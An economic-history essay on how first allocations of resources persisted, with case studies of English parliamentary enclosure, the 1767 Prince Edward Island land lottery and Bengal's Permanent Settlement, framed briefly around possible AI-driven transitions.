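# First allocations of land, minerals, water, spectrum and orbits: how early claimants kept their advantage, and what this suggests for AI-driven transitions

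## What a founding allocation is and how its persistence is measured

The Homestead Act of 1862 let a family in the United States claim 160 acres of public land for a fee of about ten dollars. The family received title to the land after living on it continuously for five years. American law did not recognize the Native peoples who already lived on much of that land as its owners.

A founding allocation is the first assignment of lasting rights to a resource that nobody owned, that people held in common, that a state took from others, or that had not yet been worth owning. The people, firms and states that obtain these rights are its early claimants. Lawyers have a narrower term, "initial allocation", which the casebook chapter *Allocation* uses for when a thing goes from unowned to owned. That term suits a whale or a radio frequency but fits the American prairie poorly, because Native peoples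 already lived there.

Advanced AI systems could make new resources valuable or reachable faster than law and custom adjust, and somebody would then claim them first. It is unclear whether such claims would last longer than older ones did, and the historical cases are the closest thing to evidence.

### Five ways to assign a right

Some rule has to settle who gets the resource. Five of them recur:

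- First possession gives the right to whoever first takes the thing, uses it or files for it. It rewards speed, and also knowing early where the good ground is.
- A grant comes from a ruler or an agency that picks the recipient. It rewards standing with the people who do the picking, whether through past service, connections or skill at persuasion.
- Grandfathering hands out new rights in proportion to what people already hold or use. Fishing quotas have followed past catches, and the American permits for sulfur dioxide followed past emissions. It rewards past use, including past overuse.
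- A lottery rewards luck among those who are eligible to enter.
- An auction rewards willingness and ability to pay. The seller, usually the state, collects much of the value at the start.

These categories overlap in practice. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, treat grandfathering as a form of first possession because established users get the rights. Fishermen who expect a quota therefore have a reason to fish harder now to build up a catch record. The Homestead Act combined first possession with a use condition, a duty to work, settle or operate the resource or lose the right.

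All five rules also need someone strong enough to enforce them. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, calls this "mightiest possession" and thinks it explains more of the history of ownership than first possession does. The Normans, for example, took land in England knowing that the Saxons had been there before them.

### Rent, and the cost of racing for it

Suppose a plot of land will yield, over all future years and in today's money, 100 more than it costs to bring into use. That surplus is its rent. Suppose also that ten equal rivals compete for the plot under first possession. Each has a one in ten chance of winning 100, so each is willing to spend up to 10 on getting there first, for example by buying faster horses or camping at the border. This spending is the racing cost. If all ten spend the full 10, the racing cost is 100, which uses up the plot's entire rent.

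Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, applied the same arithmetic to ten firms competing for a monopoly worth $1 million. He noted that the winner, having spent only a tenth of the prize, looks like a lottery winner, while the losers bear most of the cost and few people notice it. In the land example, the winner is 90 ahead and the nine others are each 10 behind. A historian who studies only the winner will find a large gain, even though the group as a whole gained nothing.

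A rival willing to spend 10 may spend less. In the standard model of such contests, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals that rival's share of total spending. With *n* equal rivals and a prize *V*, total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Ten rivals for a prize of 100 therefore spend 90 in total, while two spend 50. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, also warn against assuming that contestants use up the entire rent, and they note that Tullock saw less of this spending than the simple theory predicted.

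Haddock argues against first possession on the grounds that it makes people settle land too early. He adapts a model by the economist Yoram Barzel, in which Eastern farmers consider moving to a vacant Western plot. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 100 this year, 110 next year and so on, matching the East in year 10. It would be best to leave the plot empty until then. But a farmer who waits that long will find somebody else on it, because a rival will accept a loss of 10 in year 9 to own everything that comes after. Another will accept a loss of 20 in year 8 to get there before him. At a discount rate of ten per cent, this competition continues until somebody settles the plot immediately. Valued at year 10, the early settler's losses come to 1,100, which equals the whole surplus he hoped to gain.

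Lueck and Miceli give a general version in which the yearly value of a resource grows at rate *g*, the interest rate is *r*, and claiming has a fixed cost. The best time to claim is when one year's value covers a year's interest on that cost. Racers claim earlier, as soon as the present value of all future years covers the cost. Their solution implies that racers claim ln(*r*/(*r* − *g*))/*g* years too early, which is almost fourteen years when interest is ten per cent and growth is five.

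In Posner's version, the losers do most of the spending in the race, so the winner really does end up richer. In Haddock's, the winner gives up as much as the land is worth by living through ten lean years. His grandchildren on the Western farm may earn more than their Eastern cousins and look privileged, but the family's earlier sacrifice offsets that extra income. A later gap in income is therefore weak evidence of a windfall unless we also count what the early claimants gave up.

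### When the race wastes less

Haddock's result assumes that rivals are alike, an assumption Lueck and Miceli relax. If one claimant can establish a claim more cheaply than anyone else, he need only move just before his nearest competitor would break even, and he keeps the value of his cost advantage. There is no race, and so no waste, if only one person could profit from claiming, or if everybody knows who the cheapest claimant is, since the others then have no reason to enter. But rivals can copy a cheaper method, and competition removes any advantage that anyone can buy. Only advantages that nobody can imitate survive, such as talent or the luck of being nearby.

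This suggests awarding rights early, while claimants still differ and before many have spent much. In *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, Lueck (1995) used this kind of reasoning to explain why the law defines possession differently for different resources. A race to own a whole stock wastes effort but leaves the resource intact, whereas people who can own only what they take from the stock also damage the resource.

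*Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern, 2019) illustrates the problem of catch with a fishery in which each boat costs $10 a day. Three boats produce the largest net value, $10 a day. Under free entry, six boats fish because each still covers its own costs, and the net value falls to $1 a day.

Oliar and Stern also describe the drawbacks of early awards. A right that vests before the work is done may go to somebody who never does the work. A right that vests late prolongs the contest and can deter people who fear losing their investment at the last moment. Nineteenth-century whalers used different rules for different whales. A crew's claim to a slow right whale lasted only while the harpoon line held the animal to the boat. Sperm whales fought and dived, so crews often had to cut the line, and custom protected the first crew to harpoon the whale as long as that crew kept up the chase. Other crews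 could also easily see a harpoon in a whale, which matters because an early award prevents wasted effort only if rivals know about it.

*The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* goes further and argues that even a rush for water rights in the American West need not have wasted the rent. Its reasons are that no claimant knew more than the others about which sites were best, searching revealed the good ones, and others recognised the resulting claims.

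Haddock would rather have the state take title first and auction the land when it becomes worth using. Bidders then compete with money instead of racing to claim the land. Posner points out that money paid to the treasury is a transfer, whereas months spent racing are wasted. Lueck and Miceli answer that advocates of auctions seldom count the costs. The state has to survey the land, police it and choose the size of the lots, and interest groups will try to bend the rules. If that costs more than private claiming would, the auction's advantage shrinks or disappears. Haddock concedes that nobody can auction what has not yet been imagined, and for inventions he accepts first possession with a time limit, as in patents.

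Total waste of the rent therefore looks like a limiting case. Real allocations come closer to it when the claimants are more alike and the contest is longer and less clearly defined. Where claimants differed and boundaries were clear, the winners probably kept some of the rent.

### What trade corrects and what it leaves alone

None of this determines who ends up using the land, because owners can sell. In *The Federal Communications Commission*, Coase (1959) argued that the American broadcasting regulator should consider a market in frequencies. The regulator could auction the rights or give them away, as long as the holders could trade them. Economists drew from his work the Coase theorem, which says that if rights are clear and trading costs nothing, resources reach their best users whoever gets them first.

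Suppose Adams could earn 60 from a plot and Baker could earn 100. If Baker gets it first, he keeps it. If Adams gets it first, Baker offers him something between 60 and 100, perhaps 80, and Adams sells. Baker farms the plot in both cases, but he has the full 100 in the first and only 20 in the second, where Adams has the other 80. If the state had auctioned the plot, Baker would have won it for slightly over 60, and the money would have gone to the treasury. As Lueck and Miceli point out, when trade is frictionless, the first assignment doesn't affect efficiency, but it still determines who is wealthy.

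Real trade has costs, such as finding the buyer, checking the title and haggling. If these came to more than 40 in the example, the sale would not happen and Adams would keep the plot. The theorem is a benchmark for spotting such obstacles, not a guarantee that trade will eventually correct a poor first allocation.

### Three kinds of persistence

"The early claimants kept their advantage" can mean that they or their heirs still hold the asset, that they are still rich, or that ownership is still divided as it was at the start. A case may show one of these without the others. Suppose ten families receive all the land in a district, and a century later ten unrelated companies own it in ten blocks of the same size. The pattern of ownership would be the same whether the families sold at a good price and are still rich or lost everything in the first bad decade.

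Holder persistence means that the original claimants or their heirs are still better off. Researchers cannot establish this from a land register alone, because it stops recording Adams once he sells. They have to follow people or firms, including those who sold, through censuses, wills, tax rolls or company accounts. They also need to know how similar people who got nothing fared.

Distribution persistence means that ownership stays as concentrated as the founding allocation made it, whoever the owners now are. It can be measured without tracing owners, by comparing surveys of the same area from two different dates. Both surveys must measure concentration in the same way, for example by the share of land in the largest tenth of holdings. It is harder to show that the founding allocation is the cause, because dry country, for instance, may favour large ranches under any allocation rule.

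Rule persistence means that the allocation rule, or the priority it created, stays in force. It can be seen in statutes, court decisions and what officials do in a shortage, when honoring an old priority leaves someone else with less. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, which covers fisheries and oil and gas, offers one explanation of why rules last. Low-cost users learn to earn rents under the existing rules, invest in skills and equipment that suit them, and then resist reform. The high-cost users who want reform cannot offer enough to buy them out, so the old rules survive even where they waste much of the total value.

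Lawmakers also have an efficiency reason to leave old rights alone. Haddock opposes first possession as a rule for new resources, but he wants courts to enforce the titles it has already created. The resources claimants used in racing for land cannot be recovered whatever the courts decide, and owners who fear losing their land will not invest in it.

For holder and distribution persistence, it is hard to show that the first allocation caused the later outcome. Early claimants were seldom a random sample. According to Lueck and Miceli, the people who win races have lower costs or better information, and such people might have prospered anyway. They also point out that secure property rights may encourage investment, but investment also influences which rights people establish. A researcher therefore needs an instrument, which in economics means something that changed who held the right and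 affected the outcome only through that change.

A natural experiment is a historical event that assigned people or places to different treatments almost at random, so that their outcomes can be compared. A land lottery is the clearest case. If a thousand people enter and a hundred win, winners and losers should be alike on average before the draw, in ambition and family money as well as in things that no archive recorded. A gap between the two groups twenty years later is then probably the effect of winning. If the gap has closed among their grandchildren, the advantage had ended by that generation.

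Critics of persistence studies dispute some of this method's best-known results. Its findings apply only to the people who entered that draw, in that place, with land of that quality. Because every entrant lived under the same rule, researchers cannot use a lottery to learn what an auction or a grant would have done. For that, they need comparable places that used different rules.

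## Enclosure of the English commons, 1750–1830

In many English villages in 1750, a farmer's land lay in strips scattered across a few very large fields with no fences between the holdings. He owned his strips but could not farm them entirely as he liked, because the whole village grazed its animals on the stubble after the harvest. The common lay beyond these open fields and might include meadow, rough pasture, marsh and woodland. Villagers kept cows there, cut turf and furze for fuel, and dug clay and stone for building. Some of these common rights belonged in law to a particular farm or cottage, while others rested only on custom.

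Enclosure ended common rights and replaced the strips in the open fields with compact, fenced, private farms. Landowners had been doing this by agreement since the Middle Ages, but enclosing a whole parish (the local unit of administration, usually a village) this way required every owner's consent. That was easiest where there were only one or two owners. Elsewhere people enclosed what they could. In 1838, one farm in Elmstone Hardwicke, Gloucestershire, was 72 per cent enclosed, with the rest of its land still in the open fields and the common.

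In the eighteenth century landowners began regularly asking Parliament for acts to get around the holdouts. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, count 5,383 such acts and estimate that a third of English parishes enclosed this way.

### From petition to award

The owners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament the draft with a list showing each landowner, the value of their holding and whether they were for, against or neutral. Until 1836 no law set how much support was needed. In practice Parliament looked for support from the owners of about three quarters or four fifths of the land by value, and it sometimes accepted less. One large owner could therefore outvote dozens of small ones.

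A committee of MPs, mostly from the same county or the next one, checked the bill against Parliament's procedural rules and heard objections. About a fifth of bills failed. If the bill became law, a surveyor mapped the parish, and commissioners, usually three of them, held meetings where people came to prove their rights. The commissioners then published an award, which listed who would get which block of land. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, this took just over three years from first meeting to final award. Anyone who objected to the commissioners' decisions could appeal to the courts.

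Enclosure was a form of grandfathering, since the commissioners allotted private land in proportion to the old rights that people could prove. Rights attached to land were fairly safe. People who had merely been in the habit of using the common had no legal claim to compensation and generally got none. At Croston in Lancashire, two families with manorial claims received almost 600 of one common's 800 acres. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, the commissioners rejected 12 to 15 per cent of claims on the commons, and villagers lost the right to gather fuel there.

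The owner of the tithe did much better. A tithe was a right to a share of the parish's farm produce, and by this time it was often in private hands. Many acts replaced it with land. In an earlier version of their paper, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) cite the historian Michael Turner's estimate that tithe owners received a fifth or a sixth of the open fields and an eighth or a ninth of the commons. Turner thought this was almost certainly more than the tithe had been worth. The other landowners also had to pay for the tithe owner's fences.

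Everybody else paid for their own fencing, along with a share of the cost of the lawyers, the survey, the commissioners and the new roads. Turner put the average total at £12 an acre or more. For a farmer with 20 acres, that came to £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and most of it fell due around the time of the enclosure.

### An award in an invented parish

Suppose a parish has 1,000 acres of equally good land, of which 840 are open field and 160 are common. A large landowner owns 630 acres of strips and the tithe. A smallholder owns 21 acres of strips, and several middling farmers own the other 189. A cottager owns no land but has always grazed one cow on the common, as her mother did.

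The large owner has three quarters of the privately owned land, so he can probably get an enclosure act without anyone else's support. The commissioners first set aside 160 acres for the tithe, a sixth of the open fields and an eighth of the common. They divide the remaining 840 acres among the owners in proportion to their strips. By coincidence, each owner gets the same acreage he had held in strips.

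The smallholder still has 21 acres, now in one block that the village can no longer graze, but he has nowhere else to put his animals. He also owes £252. If nobody will lend him the money and land sells at £36 an acre, he must sell seven acres to pay. Suppose the large owner buys them.

| | Before | Under the award | After paying the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large owner | 630 acres of strips, and the tithe | 790 acres | 797 acres |
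| Smallholder | 21 acres of strips | 21 acres | 14 acres |
| Middling farmers | 189 acres of strips | 189 acres | 189 acres |
| Cottager | one cow on the common | nothing | nothing |

The large owner started with 30 times as much land as the smallholder. He had almost 38 times as much after the award and 57 times as much after the sale. The gap widened even though the commissioners divided the land strictly in proportion, because the tithe was converted into land and the smallholder could not borrow. The conversion makes the increase in inequality look larger than it was, since the tithe was already wealth. Measured inequality in land would have risen even if the tithe owner had received no more than a fair price.

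What the cottager receives depends on whether her cottage had a documented grazing right. If it had the right to graze one cow, out of 70 such rights on the common, the commissioners might have given its owner a seventieth of the remaining 140 acres, or two acres. That may not be enough to feed a cow all year. If she rented the cottage, the two acres would have gone to her landlord.

### What enclosure did to yields and to inequality

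In 1808 Arthur Young, an agricultural writer and strong advocate of enclosure, compared two neighbouring Cambridgeshire parishes that he said had the same soil. Wheat yielded 24 bushels an acre in Childersley, which was enclosed, and 16 in Hardwicke, which still had its common fields.

Heldring and colleagues tried to make this comparison for the whole country. They relied mainly on surveys that officials made for the 1836 tithe reform. The surveys give wheat yields for 3,641 of the rural parishes in the study, 1,163 of which had enclosed by act of Parliament. They also list the value of more than eight million plots, which the researchers used to calculate a Gini coefficient of land value for each parish. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone listed owns land of the same value, to 1, when one person owns all of it.

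Simple comparisons showed only small differences. In the 2022 version, Heldring and colleagues reported that parishes enclosed by Parliament had yields 3 per cent higher and a Gini 4 points higher (on a scale of 100) than other parishes. But many of those other parishes had already enclosed by agreement, so they already had some of the benefits. They had often been able to agree because a few people owned nearly everything, so they were already unequal too. Comparing the two groups therefore understates the effects of enclosure.

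To get round this, Heldring and colleagues used differences between Parliament's committees as an instrument. Some groups of local MPs seem to have applied the rules more strictly than others. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest other parishes that had succeeded. Where this share was high, the parish probably faced a lenient committee, and it was more likely to have enclosed, whether or not it had much to gain.

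With this method, Heldring and colleagues find that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent and the Gini coefficient by 0.22, against an average of 0.74. The estimates did not change between 2022 and 2024, but they are imprecise. Using the more cautious of the paper's standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 per cent to more than 80 per cent for the yield effect, and from about 0.02 to 0.42 for the Gini effect.

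The method also assumes that the committees' leniency had no connection with farming except through enclosure. In support of this, the success rate of nearby petitions was unrelated to a parish's taxes in 1525, its soil's suitability for wheat, or the number of nobles living there in 1700. But when the nearest parishes are left out of the success rate, the estimated effect on yields persists until about 100 have been removed, then declines to zero. This may be because distant parishes faced different committees, which would not undermine the method. It may also be because successful petitions and good harvests happened to cluster in the same regions, which would. Controls for location and soil make this second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

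The 2024 version adds a separate test using rents on charity-owned plots. Rents on plots that went through parliamentary enclosure rose by about a quarter relative to plots that did not, with no sign of a difference in the decades before. Under some strong assumptions, this corresponds to a productivity increase of about 7.5 per cent. Heldring and colleagues prefer their yield estimate because it includes the effects of methods farmers adopted after enclosure, such as growing turnips and rotating four crops.

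### Allen's doubts

The older dispute began with rents. According to Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, landowners enclosed because they expected higher rents, and they usually got them. Allen asked whether rents rose because enclosed farms produced more or because landlords used enclosure to take a larger share of what the farms already produced.

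Robert Allen used data on 231 farms that Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed parishes. Since rents were higher after enclosure, he concluded that much of the landowners' gain was a transfer from their tenants. He later estimated that wheat yields were only 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes.

Allen's sample of farms also has problems. Nobody knows how Young chose the farms, and the only clue is that he met the farmers at York races. Allen also compared enclosed parishes with open ones without using an instrumental variable. Still, in the 2022 version of their paper, Heldring and colleagues restricted their own data to the area Allen had studied and got the same result for yields.

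The two sides are closer than their figures of 45 per cent and 1.9 per cent suggest. The larger figure applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on the committee they faced. These parishes probably still had much open land and a lot to gain. The average effect across all parishes was much smaller. The 2024 paper describes the difference in two ways that don't quite match. Its introduction puts the average effect 75 to 78 per cent below the main estimate, whereas its appendix attributes 75 per cent of the gap between the simple comparison and the main estimate to this difference between parishes. If we take the 3 per cent from the 2022 simple comparison, the two descriptions imply an average effect on yields of between 10 and 14 per cent.

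Enclosure probably did make English farming more productive, moderately on average and more where open fields had survived intact. That weakens the claim that higher rents were only a transfer, but it doesn't show that tenants or labourers shared in the gain.

### Smallholders and the poor

The best evidence on smallholders comes from Northamptonshire, where the historian J. M. Neeson compared parishes that enclosed with parishes that did not. The number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in the enclosed parishes and did not change in the others. This fits the story of the man with 21 acres who had to sell, but it doesn't show how the sellers fared afterwards.

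The evidence on cottagers, people with little or no land, has changed between versions of the same study. Heldring and colleagues reported in 2022, and again in a January 2023 revision, that enclosure reduced the share of cottagers. The main text of the 2024 version relies on migration instead. In the 1851 census, parishes that Parliament had enclosed were more likely to be among those that sent the largest share of their migrants to the industrial north. But migrants from these parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, and many of the parishes were simply close to the northern towns.

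Karl Marx called the enclosure acts robbery and thought they drove the rural poor into the factories. Most historians now think the commissioners who carried out the acts were honest, but they disagree about how much the poor had to lose. The economic historian Jane Humphries has emphasised the value of common rights to women and children, who could use them to support a family without earning wages. Leigh Shaw-Taylor, another economic historian, has argued that few labourers held such rights by the time Parliament enclosed their parishes.

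Both can be right, because a cow may have been worth a great deal to the families that could keep one, even if few could. Much depends on whether we count the people who held a legal right to the common or those who used it. Shaw-Taylor's point is strongest for grazing rights, which often belonged to particular cottages and holdings. It is weaker for fuel and other things that villagers gathered by custom, because a list of legal rights would leave out many of those villagers. The more labourers lacked provable rights, the fewer people the commissioners had to compensate.

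The estimates of inequality do not settle this either. The Gini covers only people who owned or farmed a plot in the tithe surveys, so the 0.22 leaves out labourers who did neither, and they include some of the people who are supposed to have lost the most.

### How much of England's land concentration came from enclosure

In the 1870s, the government published a Return of Owners of Land, which confirmed that a small minority owned most of the country. The enclosure acts can explain only part of this, because land was also very unequally divided in parishes that Parliament had not enclosed. In the tithe surveys, the average Gini coefficient was 0.71 in those parishes and 0.78 in the parishes that Parliament had enclosed.

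If enclosure raised the Gini by the full 0.22 in one parish out of three, it raised the average across all parishes by about 0.07. Without it, the average would have been roughly 0.67 instead of 0.74. These figures measure inequality within parishes and count tenants as people who own nothing. They don't capture the combined holdings of a landowner with estates in twenty parishes, and the Return was largely about such people. Parish figures therefore cannot show how much enclosure helped them buy up land across the country.

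Most of the concentration of land ownership was probably older than the enclosure acts. Where a few families already owned nearly all the land, they had often enclosed it by agreement, without Parliament. Where ownership was more divided, the acts let the larger owners enclose over the objections of the smaller ones, and the awards then gave the larger owners most of the common because they already owned most of the fields.

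## Colonial land grants in Prince Edward Island and British India

English enclosure mostly gave land to people who already owned some in the same parish. In its colonies, Britain could give land to people who had never seen it, as it did in 1767 on Prince Edward Island, off the Atlantic coast of what is now Canada. In Bengal, in 1793, British rulers gave landlords' rights to the men who had been collecting the land tax. Prince Edward Island forced its landlords to sell in 1875, and Indian states abolished landlords' rights in the 1950s.

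### The lottery of 1767

France ceded the Island of St. John, later renamed Prince Edward Island, to Britain in 1763. The Mi'kmaq people had lived there since long before the French came, but the British government treated the land as its own to give away. The surveyor Samuel Holland divided the island into 67 lots, nearly all of about 20,000 acres. On 23 July 1767, as Bumsted (1979) recounts in *British Colonial Policy and the Island of St. John, 1763-1767*, the government distributed the lots to applicants by lottery. It held back only a few. Most of the winners were army and navy officers thought to have some claim on the government's gratitude.

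Officials first decided which applicants deserved a lot, and the draw decided only which lot each of them received. Unlike the land lotteries in the American state of Georgia, it therefore doesn't allow a comparison between winners and similar people who lost.

In return, the new owners, known as proprietors, had to settle the land and pay for the colony's administration through quitrents, annual payments to the Crown (Bumsted, *The Origins of the Land Question on Prince Edward Island, 1767-1805*). Each proprietor had ten years to bring in 100 Protestant settlers from outside Britain, according to the Government of Prince Edward Island's *English Settlement* (2023). If they had all done so, the island would have had about 6,400 settlers by 1777.

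Most proprietors never moved there. Twelve years after the draw, 49 of the 67 lots had no settlers. After 18 years, 23 lots were still empty and another 12 had only 36 families between them.

### Why nobody took the land back

A use condition works only if somebody takes land away from owners who break it. In 1781 the island's governor, Walter Patterson, auctioned eight lots and six half-lots whose owners had not paid their quitrents. He had the British Treasury's backing, and he bought some of the land himself. The sale caused an outcry, the original owner of one half-lot got it back, and the British government eventually replaced Patterson. Enforcement depended on a governor who stood to gain from it and on a distant government that had chosen the proprietors.

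The proprietors had little reason to settle their lots quickly. Recruiting settlers and shipping them across the Atlantic was expensive, while an empty lot cost almost nothing to keep if the owner didn't pay the quitrent. Settlers were also reluctant to come, because they wanted to own their farms rather than pay rent to a landlord overseas. In Haddock's model, leaving land empty can be the best choice until it is worth farming. This is a weak defence of the proprietors, since some people would have farmed the island if they could have owned their farms.

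Residents began protesting soon after 1770. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *PEI Land Question* describes their demand that the proprietors meet their obligations or give up their land. In 1838 a party that wanted the Crown to take back the neglected lots won the colony's election, but the British government refused. In the 1860s a Tenant League organised farmers to withhold their rent.

Officials also looked for a price at which tenants could buy their farms. In the early 1860s, commissioners settled on "twenty years' purchase", meaning twenty times the annual rent, but their award never took effect. According to *History of Prince Edward Island*, a tenant who paid £5 a year could have bought his farm for £100, with a tenth off for cash or the option to spread payments over up to ten years. These terms would have given the landlord roughly what a willing seller might expect, with no deduction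 for a century of neglected duties.

### The compulsory purchase of 1875

Meanwhile, the island's government was buying estates from landlords who were willing to sell. According to an MP quoted in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the government spent £106,144 on estates between 1861 and 1871, and only about 400,000 acres remained to be bought. That was about 30 per cent of the island. The MP expected the government to buy the rest within a few years and saw no need to force landlords to sell.

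The island joined Canada in 1873, and two years later its legislature passed the Land Purchase Act, which compelled the remaining large landlords to sell. Commissioners decided what each estate was worth, and some of their awards were appealed. The Supreme Court of Prince Edward Island's *Judgments of the Supreme Court, delivered in Hilary Term, 1876* deals with these cases.

The landlords received public money. The Act mentioned a sum of $800,000, which Canada had agreed to advance when the island joined. Hansard records that Lord Penzance asked in the House of Lords whether this was the most the landlords could receive. If it had bought all 400,000 acres, the average price would have been $2 an acre. This is only a rough guide, because the commissioners valued each estate separately.

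Tenants who wanted to own their farms then had to pay for them. *History of Prince Edward Island*, written when the Act was new, called it unjust to both sides because the landlord could not refuse to sell and the tenant had to pay "a comparatively high price". The book still described the Act as necessary, since land prices were rising and delay would leave tenants worse off, but said it would have been better for Britain to pay the compensation. Instead, Canadian taxpayers and the tenants bought out grants that Britain had made in return for duties few proprietors had performed.

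The landlord system lasted 108 years, a clear case of rule persistence. Titles from 1767 stayed valid even though most owners had broken the conditions attached to them. Ownership also stayed concentrated for most of that time, though voluntary sales had made it less concentrated before 1875. The evidence for holder persistence is much weaker, because lots changed hands by sale and inheritance. *Lady landlords on PEI* notes that many of the landlords in 1875 were women. Compensation went to whoever owned the land by then, and some of those owners may have paid full price for it.

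The MP who objected to compulsion also worried about tenants in Ireland, which he called "an island nearer home". He was right to see a wider movement. Aulakh (2022) studies Prince Edward Island's Act alongside laws of 1868 in Punjab and 1870 in Ireland, which also strengthened the position of people farming land they did not own.

### How Bengal's tax collectors became landlords

The East India Company, a British trading company that came to rule much of India, gained the right to collect the land tax in Bengal and Bihar in 1765. The land tax was the most important tax, and it still supplied 60 per cent of British revenue in India in 1841.

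Under the Mughal emperors, the collectors had been officials whom the state could move or replace. When Mughal power declined in the early eighteenth century, many of them made themselves hereditary local rulers. Banerjee and Iyer (2005) point out in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* that the British mistook these men, called zamindars, for large farmers.

The Permanent Settlement of 1793 declared the zamindars owners of the land and fixed their tax permanently. The peasants who already lived on the land and worked it became their tenants. The zamindars could set rents, evict peasants who did not pay, and sell their rights or leave them to their children. *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India* (Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, 2012) quotes a colonial official who said that some of the estates were larger than English counties. The Company did not map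 the fields or record who farmed them, whereas Parliament's enclosure commissioners had invited people to prove their rights.

The fixed tax became more valuable to the landlords over time. Suppose a zamindar collected 110 rupees in rent in 1793 and owed 100 in tax, which left him 10. If rising prices and better harvests later doubled his rents to 220, the government would still get 100 and he would keep 120, twelve times as much as before. Prices and productivity both rose in the nineteenth century, and Banerjee and Iyer say the landlords grew rich. These landlords were not necessarily from the families that held the rights in 1793, since the rights could be sold.

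In most of Madras and Bombay, the British instead taxed each cultivator directly, under a system called raiyatwari. Officials surveyed the fields and gave the cultivator a written record that served as legal title, but they could raise the tax when the land produced more. In the North-West Provinces and Punjab, the British usually made a village body responsible for the tax, under a system called mahalwari. Some of these bodies had many members, while others consisted of a single family that was effectively a landlord.

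The choice often depended on who won an argument. In Madras, the administrator Thomas Munro wanted to deal with cultivators, while the Board of Revenue wanted to deal with landlords. Each side claimed that its system was the ancient custom of the region and would raise production, protect peasants in bad years and keep the revenue steady. The Board won at first, but Munro went to London and persuaded the Company's directors to overrule it.

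### Farming after the landlords had gone

Banerjee and Iyer asked whether these tax systems still affected farming after independence in 1947. They used records from the 1870s and 1880s to estimate how much of each district had been outside landlord control. They then compared farming in 166 districts from 1956 to 1987, allowing for differences in climate, soil, altitude and the length of British rule.

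Districts without landlords did better on almost every measure. Their yields were 16 per cent higher across 15 major crops, and 23 per cent higher for wheat. They used 43 per cent more fertiliser, irrigated more of their land and planted more of the new high-yielding seeds. Infant mortality was 40 per cent lower. Differences in investment explained most of the yield gap, which shrank by 78 per cent across all crops when Banerjee and Iyer allowed for irrigation, fertiliser and seeds.

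Banerjee and Iyer think the British were more likely to have put landlords in places with good prospects than in places that were going to do badly anyway, because landlord districts had more rain and deeper soil. They also compared 35 districts that each bordered a district with the other system, and found almost the same gap in yields.

The second check used the date of conquest as an instrument. Munro's victory had set a precedent, and opinion in Britain had turned towards dealing directly with peasants, so districts that came under British control between 1820 and 1856 seldom got landlords. The policy changed again after the revolt of 1857, when the British wanted powerful landlords on their side in the newly annexed province of Oudh. If conquest between 1820 and 1856 affected later farming only through the tax system, comparing those districts with others shows the system's effect.

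The results point the same way but are hard to take literally. They imply that wheat yields were about twice as high in areas without landlords, while the estimate for all 15 crops is too imprecise to exclude zero effect. Banerjee and Iyer suspect errors in the old records inflate these figures, and prefer the simple comparison.

Before 1965, the difference in overall yields was small and could have been due to chance. It then tripled as the government spread new seeds and fertiliser through the countryside, even though most states had abolished the landlord system more than a decade earlier.

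Banerjee and Iyer offer a political explanation. They think a history of oppression left peasants and the local elite unwilling to work together, so people in landlord areas fought over land while people elsewhere demanded schools, roads and irrigation. After 1965, states where landlords had dominated spent 29 rupees per person on development, compared with 49 in the other states. The former landlord states also passed almost twice as many land reforms. *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenancy* adds some support, finding that households in landlord districts belong to fewer community organisations and are less willing to solve local problems together.

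The explanation relies heavily on comparisons between whole states, which differed in many other ways. When Banerjee and Iyer compared only districts within the same state, the gaps fell by about half. The late timing is also disputed. Banerjee and Iyer found no sign in their small sample of colonial harvests that areas without landlords were ahead before independence, but *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* reports that they were.

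### The Central Provinces

A more serious objection concerns the Central Provinces, which the British organised in the 1860s and where they made village headmen the owners of the land. Banerjee and Iyer therefore counted almost all of the region as landlord territory, like Bengal.

Iversen and colleagues went back to the original tax reports and found a mixed system. Officials had measured every field, and many tenants had rights that the headmen could not override. Some could pass their farms to their children at a rent the headman could not raise. Iversen and colleagues counted these protected tenants' land as outside landlord control. In the districts that Banerjee and Iyer had treated as wholly landlord-controlled, the share of protected land ranged from 10 per cent in Mandla to 63 per cent in Betul.

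They then repeated the comparison, first with the new figures and then without the Central Provinces. The table shows the estimated advantage of a district with no landlords over one with only landlords. An asterisk marks a gap that is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

| | Banerjee and Iyer's coding | Central Provinces recoded | Central Provinces left out |
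|---|---|---|---|
| Share of land irrigated | +6.5 points | +2.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Fertiliser, kg per hectare | +10.7* | +8.3* | +3.4 |
| Yield of 15 crops | +16%* | +9% | −3% |
| Rice yield | +17%* | +11% | −2% |
| Wheat yield | +23%* | +19%* | +5% |

Only 21 of the 166 districts changed, yet most of the results no longer pass the test. Iversen and colleagues conclude that the original findings rest on "fragile historical and statistical foundations".

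Leaving out the Central Provinces weakens the original result more than the other version of their test, which recodes them. With the new coding, the estimates shrink but remain positive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for overall yields runs from about −6 to +24 per cent, which includes both no effect and the original estimate of 16 per cent. Without the Central Provinces, there is no need to agree on how to classify them, and the interval runs from about −19 to +12 per cent, which excludes the original estimate.

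Iversen and colleagues also repeated the test based on conquest dates, using a slightly different period, but the margins of error are so large that this adds little. Their argument about the comparison of neighbouring districts is more persuasive. In western Uttar Pradesh, only one of the nine districts in the comparison counted as non-landlord by Banerjee and Iyer's own cut-off.

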